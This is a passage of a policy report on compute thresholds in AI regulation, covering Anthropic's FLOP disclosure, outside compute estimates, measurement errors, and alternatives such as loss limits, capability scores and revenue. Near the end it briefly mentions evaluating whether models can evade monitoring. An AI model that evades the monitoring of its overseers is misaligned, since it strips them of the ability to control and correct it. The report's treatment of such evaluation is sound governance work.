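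Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same statement on X and added that it mattered for regulation. Kaplan and McCandlish are listed first and second on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the source of the 6 × P × D rule, so neither is likely to have confused a count of operations with a speed. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL. This rules out the narrowest reading, that Anthropic counted only pre-training, but it is still unclear whether the RL part includes the rollouts.

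机器之心 gives the fullest account of Kaplan's reasoning. It reports his view that algorithms have improved so quickly that the compute of a training run has become a poor guide to a model's capability, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need a great deal of it. The article's paraphrase treats synthetic data and RL as though they were separate from the FLOP of "a single training run", but a translated paraphrase is weak evidence of how Anthropic counts compute. McCandlish's clarification settles the question for RL, but no comparable statement settles it for synthetic data.

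Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25. The disclosure also supports that position, and 机器之心 connects it to the proposal.

### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

Anthropic doesn't publish the parameter counts, token counts or GPU-hours that the standard formulas use, so outsiders estimate its training compute from other evidence. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, has published some of the most detailed estimates.

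One way to estimate training compute is to take a company's total computing capacity, assume that some share of it was used to train one model for some number of months, and apply the hardware method. The capacity is easy to misread. In a discussion of *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* (Nesov, 2026), Nesov separates two forecasts by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2026. One was 5 to 6 gigawatts, which included computing that cloud companies use to serve Claude to their own customers. The other was 2 gigawatts or more, which Nesov takes to be what Anthropic controls itself and could use for training. Using the larger figure would double or triple the estimate.

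The speed at which a model has to write limits its size, because each pass through the model requires reading its parameters from memory. Nesov assumes a target of 80 tokens per second and a threefold speedup from speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. Each pass can then take up to 37.5 milliseconds. A GB200 chip takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, and half of that memory holds parameters, so each rack that shares the model adds 12 milliseconds. Reading the stored conversation adds 12 more in total. Two racks take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, so the model has to fit on two. At 4 bits per parameter, half the memory of two racks holds about 27 trillion parameters.

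That is a ceiling, and for 2026 Nesov assumed a model of 10 trillion parameters, about 1.3 trillion of them active. The next step is to guess how much text the developer used. Nesov assumes that developers choose the "compute-optimal" ratio, the balance of model size and data that gives the best model for a given amount of compute. With r training tokens per active parameter, the architecture method becomes:

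C = 6 × P × (r × P) = 6rP²

For 1.3 trillion active parameters and a ratio of 120, the result is 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov's figure was 1.3 × 10^27, for a model that was "probably Mythos 5", one of Anthropic's largest. A comment under another LessWrong post, *my picture of the present in ai*, uses the same ratio to argue that Anthropic's Mythos was plausibly among the first models large enough to fully use 10^27 FLOP.

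Because P is squared, a twofold error in the parameter count becomes a fourfold error in the compute. Developers may also train on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, since a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. They may train on less if they run out of good text.

A third method starts from prices. Claude Opus 4.6 is priced at $5 per million input tokens, and Nesov suggests that Anthropic might keep about 70% of that as gross margin. Processing a million tokens would then cost Anthropic $1.50. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, each chip has to process 1.33 million tokens an hour to match that cost. Each token takes 2 operations per active parameter, so the number of active parameters can be calculated from the chip's speed. The table shows how much the answer depends on the remaining guesses. This simplified version of the method ignores output tokens and the other types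 of chip that Anthropic uses.

| Precision and utilisation when serving the model | Tokens per parameter in training | Active parameters | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 30% | 60 | 400 billion | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| BF16, 40% | 60 | 530 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| BF16, 65% | 60 | 870 billion | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| BF16, 65% | 120 | 870 billion | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| FP8, 65% | 120 | 1.7 trillion | 2.2 × 10^27 |

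The price and margin are the same in every row, yet the estimates range from just over half of California's threshold to more than twenty times it. The margin is also a guess, and none of these methods measures RL.

### Nesov's revision

Nesov had guessed that the initial pre-training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in FP8. That guess then had to be reconciled with Anthropic's disclosure, which put at least some of these models below 10^26. Replying to backslashN, Nesov considered what would follow if the true number were four times lower, and noted that Anthropic had not specified what kind of FLOP it meant.

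| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3 × 10^26 | about 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Precision | FP8 | BF16 |
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation | 60% to 70% | about 40% |

The utilisation row is derived from the model's price. A model with half as many active parameters would be much cheaper to serve, so at the same price and margin the chips must be doing less useful work. If all the other assumptions had stayed fixed, utilisation would have had to be about 30%. Nesov preferred to spread the correction over several assumptions, and Anthropic's statement does not show which of them was wrong.

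The first three rows show how the operation count depends on numerical precision. Fifty thousand H100s working in FP8 at 40% utilisation would perform 3 × 10^26 operations in about 88 days. Half as many chips working in BF16, at half the peak speed, would perform a quarter as many operations, 7.5 × 10^25, in the same time. If an estimator had the right number of chips but wrongly assumed FP8, the estimate would be twice the true count. The error would be larger for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which by Nesov's figures are 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, instead of the usual two.

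A plain count of 9 × 10^25 operations is the same number in any format. Precision matters when someone converts from chips and hours, and it would also matter if a developer adjusted its count. Some engineers think in BF16 equivalents, with each FP8 operation counting as half. On that scale, a run of 1.8 × 10^26 FP8 operations would be 9 × 10^25. SB 53 doesn't adjust for precision, so the run would be over the threshold. Anthropic may well have meant the plain count, but its statement is also consistent with an adjusted one.

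Nesov's estimates for larger models fell by similar factors. Nesov now assumes 3 × 10^26 BF16 operations for Fable 5.0 and has lowered the guess for Anthropic's next big pre-training run from 6 × 10^27 in FP8 to 1.5 × 10^27 in BF16. These are guesses, and the disclosure constrains them only loosely because it doesn't name the models below 10^26.

### What would settle a model's legal status

To place one Claude model on either side of SB 53's line, Anthropic would have to add:

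- a total for that model, rather than a statement about most models
- whether the total goes back to the original run, if the model is a further-trained version of an earlier one
- which parts of RL it covers, including rollouts that never reached an update and the running of judge models
- how it treats synthetic data and text from a larger model that served as a teacher
- whether it is a plain count of operations, with a multiplication and its addition as two, or an adjusted one
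- how Anthropic measured it and how large the error could be

Almost none of this would matter for a model at 10^25 FLOP, because no plausible correction would multiply its total by ten, but nearly every item could change whether a model at 9 × 10^25 crosses the threshold. The phrase "considerably less" suggests that some Claude models are well below the threshold, but it doesn't identify them.

Nesov suspects that Anthropic keeps training its base models between releases, and that Fable 5.2 is a further-trained Fable 5.0 rather than a model trained from scratch. Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, cumulative compute, which is what SB 53 counts, could be much larger than the compute of the latest run.

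The statement alone is therefore not enough to determine whether any particular Claude release of 2026 was above or below 10^26. This includes Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the models for which 机器之心 lists loss figures. "Most" allows a sizeable minority above 10^26, and the models that "pushed the frontier" could be from either the Opus or the Fable line. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below the threshold, that Opus 5.0 may be, and that the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 are above it. Anthropic has not confirmed any of these guesses.

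The statement also covers only released models, whereas SB 53's definition of a frontier developer depends on training. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, but do not give their compute. Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next model to January 2027, and once that run starts, the compute it intends to use will also count. A company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer, so a statement about most of its models cannot establish whether it is one.

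## What the measurement gaps mean for compute thresholds

One criticism of compute thresholds is that companies and outsiders measure compute badly. Another is that compute would be a poor guide to a model's capability even if measured perfectly. Better counting rules can address only the first criticism, so it matters which one a piece of evidence supports.

The twofold difference between ways of counting one RL run, the unpublished utilisation figures and the gaps in the EU's and California's definitions are all measurement problems. Anthropic's disclosure revealed another, because outsiders had overestimated its models' compute. But it also showed that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which would be just as much of a problem for a 10^26 threshold if every outside estimate had been exact.

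### How many models would change sides

Measurement errors matter only for models close enough to a threshold that the error could put them on the wrong side. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's total AI computing and assumed that 40% of it would train released models. They divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP, 24 above 10^26 and 2 above 10^27.

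Suppose the number of models falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes between these points. Then:

N(f × T) = N(T) × f^(−s)

N(T) is the number of models above a threshold T, f is the factor by which estimates are wrong, and s is the slope, which is about 0.51 between 10^25 and 10^26 and 1.08 between 10^26 and 10^27. The table shows how many models would land on the wrong side of the threshold if every estimate were off by the same factor in the same direction, assuming the forecast is the true distribution.

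| Error in every estimate | Above 10^25, estimated below | Below 10^25, estimated above | Above 10^26, estimated below | Below 10^26, estimated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (a factor of 1.3) | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 times | 23 | 32 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 times | 53 | about 170 | 22 | 53 |

The 170 is the least certain number, because it assumes that the line continues down to 10^24, which the forecast for 2026 doesn't cover. The others are rough too, but they show clearly enough that California's threshold is more sensitive to underestimates than the EU's. It is closer to the largest training runs, where the number of models drops off steeply. If every provider underestimated by the full 30% that the EU allows, about one in eight of the models above 10^25 would be counted as below it. The same error would put a quarter of the models above 10^26 below that threshold, and a twofold error would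 put more than half below it.

Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the total number of models above a threshold, but each misclassification still affects the company concerned. If half the estimates near 10^25 FLOP were too low by a factor of two and the other half too high by the same factor, about 28 models would be on the wrong side of the threshold, but the number above it would rise by only four or five.

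The forecast is less certain than a 30% error would suggest. Kumar and Manning's 90% range is 51 to 119 models above 10^25, and 12 to 38 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, which relies heavily on outside estimates. Its entry for Claude Opus 4, for example, gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which extends both below and above California's threshold. If outsiders have overestimated other developers' compute as they did Anthropic's, the true counts are lower.

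How large are the errors likely to be? Some estimates for RL were wrong by a factor of 30 or more, but such an error affects only the RL part of the total. If RL makes up a share q of a model's true compute and someone overestimates it by a factor f, the total is too high by a factor of:

1 + q × (f − 1)

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to a 2025 post by Epoch AI and contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Overestimating the rest tenfold would therefore have less than doubled the total. Assuming 50% utilisation for DeepSeek's R1-Zero overstates the RL compute by up to 29 times, but overstates the total, including V3's pre-training, by only about 5%. For Beam, however, raising the assumed utilisation during RL from 3% to 18% increases the total 2.7-fold and takes it over the EU's threshold.

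Underestimating RL compute has a smaller effect on the total, because the total still includes pre-training compute. If RL is half the total and a developer leaves it out, the reported figure is half the true one. Twofold errors are therefore realistic for models with a lot of RL. A tenfold error in the total would require a model whose training was nearly all RL, or an outside estimate based on very little information.

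Defining the threshold relative to the largest run so far can reduce the effect of shared errors. If everyone overestimated by the same factor, the same models would still be covered. Kumar and Manning forecast a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, whereas the number above any fixed threshold keeps growing. However, a mistake about the largest run would change the threshold for everyone, and the company that trained it may not publish how much compute it used.

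### Compute as a guide to capability

Epoch AI's post gives three reasons why compute has become a weaker proxy for what a model can do.

Some operations appear to add much more capability than others. OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. The additional reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch AI thinks the same amount of extra pre-training would have changed almost nothing. Both claims are guesses about undisclosed runs. o1 also spends longer on each answer, so the difference in scores reflects more computing at answer time as well as better training.

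R1-Zero is a cleaner example. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 10% to 71% during RL. Epoch AI's post put the RL compute at a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, in line with the estimate that DeepSeek's later disclosures showed to be far too high. Those disclosures imply 0.2% to 1%, so the RL would barely have counted toward a threshold based on total compute.

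Developers also use compute outside the usual two stages, according to the post. In distillation, the teacher model's training can matter more than the student's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training. This is as much a measurement problem as a prediction problem, since a rule could count these operations. The EU already counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, though providers need not count the teacher's training.

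Epoch AI's last point is that a finished model can do more when it has tools and more time to think, and no rule for counting training compute can account for this. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a model access to files and programs without any further training.

### Inference during training and after it

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, responds to a similar worry raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord describes two ways more inference (running a model rather than training it) could undermine thresholds. After release, a model can use more inference to answer harder questions. During development, a company can use inference to produce high-quality training data, train a better model on them, and repeat. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the post as a fellow of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research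 Institute (MIRI), which wants an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but the post doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

The evidence on inference after release is fairly reassuring for training-compute thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla grouped public test results by estimated training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best in each group. Using more tokens raised scores by less and less until they levelled off, and models with more training compute did better at every token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million.

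According to the post, this is 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order less training, but its token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders. Both figures are within the range of one to two that earlier work had suggested. If the same ratio held over three orders of magnitude, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need 3,000 to 16,000 times as many inference tokens to perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, and the flattening suggests that this wouldn't work at all.

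A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller, however, so each token takes fewer operations. If it has about a third as many parameters, as a compute-optimal developer would choose, 14 times the tokens takes only about 4.6 times the operations. The substitution may therefore require less compute than the token ratio suggests. The training compute of most closed models in the data is also an estimate, with errors that Ruiloba Portilla says are large enough to affect the exchange rate.

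The reply is less reassuring about inference during development. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of capability fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data gave factors from 27 to 32,000. Even a 27-fold annual fall would make generated reasoning much cheaper as training material. The data can't show whether companies are running the loop Ord describes, but RL post-training already has its basic elements. Inference during development can at least be counted, provided the rules include rollouts and synthetic data, whereas inference by customers after release isn't training compute under any definition.

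### Algorithmic progress

Even without these loopholes, the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as methods improve. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of model counts cited estimates that it falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and co-authors, December 2025) put the factor at about six. According to Epoch AI, the paper's method places models and tests on one capability scale, then uses data on training compute to separate the gains due to more compute from those due to better software.

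These rates can be compared directly with measurement errors. If methods improve sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in January takes about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP the following January. For each measurement error, the table shows how long progress takes to have the same effect on a threshold.

| Size of the error | At 1.8 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 months | 2 months |
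| 2 times | 14 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | nearly 4 years | 15 months |

At the faster rate, the EU's entire margin for error equals about two months of progress. If a regulator spent a year agreeing on better accounting rules but left the threshold unchanged, the threshold would probably be a worse guide to capability than it was at the start.

The estimates of how fast methods improve also depend on compute data. If outsiders overestimated the compute used for recent models by more than for older ones, they attributed too much of the improvement to compute, and methods have improved faster than the estimates suggest. If the error was the same for all models, it would not affect the estimated rate.

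Because algorithmic progress runs in one direction, a regulator could offset it by lowering the threshold on a schedule. Epoch AI accepts that this would work if only pre-training methods were changing, but doubts that it is enough when RL, synthetic data and distillation are changing too. A falling threshold would also cover more and more models. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would instead rise as runs grow. The choice depends on whether the rule is meant to catch models with a certain dangerous ability or the most advanced models of the day, because a single number can't do both for long.

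### The case for keeping thresholds

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute predicts capability imperfectly. Kumar and Manning cite the governance researchers Heim and Koessler, who argued in 2024 that a threshold works as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute is easier to quantify than other inputs such as algorithms. After listing its three issues, Epoch AI adds that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, that others can audit it afterwards, and that compute is comparable across organisations.

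Timing is the strongest of these arguments. A test can show what a model does only once the model exists, and by then a company may already be using it internally or someone may have stolen it. A planned run of 10^26 FLOP is visible months earlier. A large run is also hard to hide, since it occupies thousands of chips for weeks, uses a lot of electricity, and leaves bills and logs. RL weakens the advance warning, because rollouts can grow during a run, but a company still has to reserve the chips.

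Comparability is a weaker argument for compute thresholds, because only GPU-hours can be confirmed from bills and logs, and honest operation counts for the same RL run can still differ by a factor of two. This discrepancy is fixable, and it is tolerable in a first filter if the threshold is set low. Evaluating a model unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than missing a dangerous one, which may then never be evaluated.

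That favours a threshold of 10^25 over 10^26, even though the forecast implies that it would cover about three times as many models. The most advanced models would mostly be far enough above the lower threshold that a twofold error wouldn't change whether they were covered, and the disputed cases would be less capable models. It also favours the EU's arrangement, which allows exceptions on both sides of the threshold. California's SB 53 has no equivalent way to correct for models that its threshold misclassifies.

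### Pre-training loss as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed training limits based on how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction underlies most new capabilities. Prediction is measured by the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average of −log p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki suggests that developers agree not to pass certain levels of loss and "other measurements" until they can monitor models well enough.

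Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids the main weakness of a fixed number of FLOP. But it omits RL. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss figures and scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心 reports the values:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
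| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The three Claude models had nearly the same loss, yet the last scored over ten points higher than the first. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's view that loss gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly concludes from OpenAI's curve that nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training, because loss hardly changed between them.

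Much of this objection applies to compute too. If the RL in these models was as small as R1-Zero's, their total compute would have been nearly as flat as their loss. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. Unlike pre-training loss, though, a count of cumulative compute will include RL as it grows.

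The table also shows how hard it is to compare losses between companies. Claude's losses are less than a third of OpenAI's because the companies used different test data and units, not because Claude predicts three times as well. OpenAI tested its models on part of its own code. Even on the same text, loss per token depends on how each model divides words into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. Davidmanheim points out that this would penalise Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word and so would reach any limit on loss per token sooner.

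Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix that, and an outside body could supply a secret test text. The incentives are harder to fix. According to 机器之心, Kaplan notes that a developer could raise its measured loss by changing how it ends pre-training or by adding other training objectives, without harming the product it sells. To stay under a compute threshold, by contrast, a developer has to use less compute or misreport it. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier RL, which may be harder to align.

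The same drop in loss may not always bring the same gain in capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. The Chinese AI news site Jiqizhixin (机器之心) reports that a capability index showed no comparable acceleration.

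### Capability scores and revenue

A capability score is closer than training compute to what regulators care about, and it includes the effects of RL. Developers also have less reason to fake a low score, because they would have to make the product worse or lie about it. But a score is available only after training, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report, that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

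Scores are also comparable only when the same people test every model in the same way. Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index and 162.5 on Epoch AI's public one. Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of mostly internal tests with few links to the public data, according to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page. Anthropic's charts compare Claude in its best internal configuration with OpenAI's models as the public can use them. Even on the public index, Fable 5's uncertainty range of 159.3 to 165.8 overlaps almost completely with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. With an uncertainty of about three points either way, the gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet could be noise, but the jump to 3.7 is too large for that.

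Companies' revenues are far easier to compare than any of these, because accounting standards and auditors already exist. But revenue describes a company rather than a model, so a revenue threshold could miss a dangerous model from a start-up with rich investors and no customers, and cover a harmless one from a large retailer. DeepSeek shared its chips with a trading firm, so its sales would have revealed little about what it could build. Revenue is a good way to decide which companies can afford a risk assessment, which is roughly how SB 53 uses it, alongside compute.

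Revenue already allows comparisons between companies, while loss would need a common test and capability scores would need a common tester. Compute needs common counting rules, which seem easier to write than common tests. Only compute gives advance notice of a particular model. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models.

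Another proposal would limit the compute a company uses to improve its models, instead of limiting any one model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses of compute should count. They would rather count too much than too little, since companies would relabel their work to avoid the limit. The simplest definition they consider covers everything an AI company does, though it would leave no separate allowance for safety research. Failed runs, discarded rollouts and idle training chips would all count towards such a limit, so a regulator could set it in GPU-hours, adjusted for the type of chip, without knowing the utilisation.
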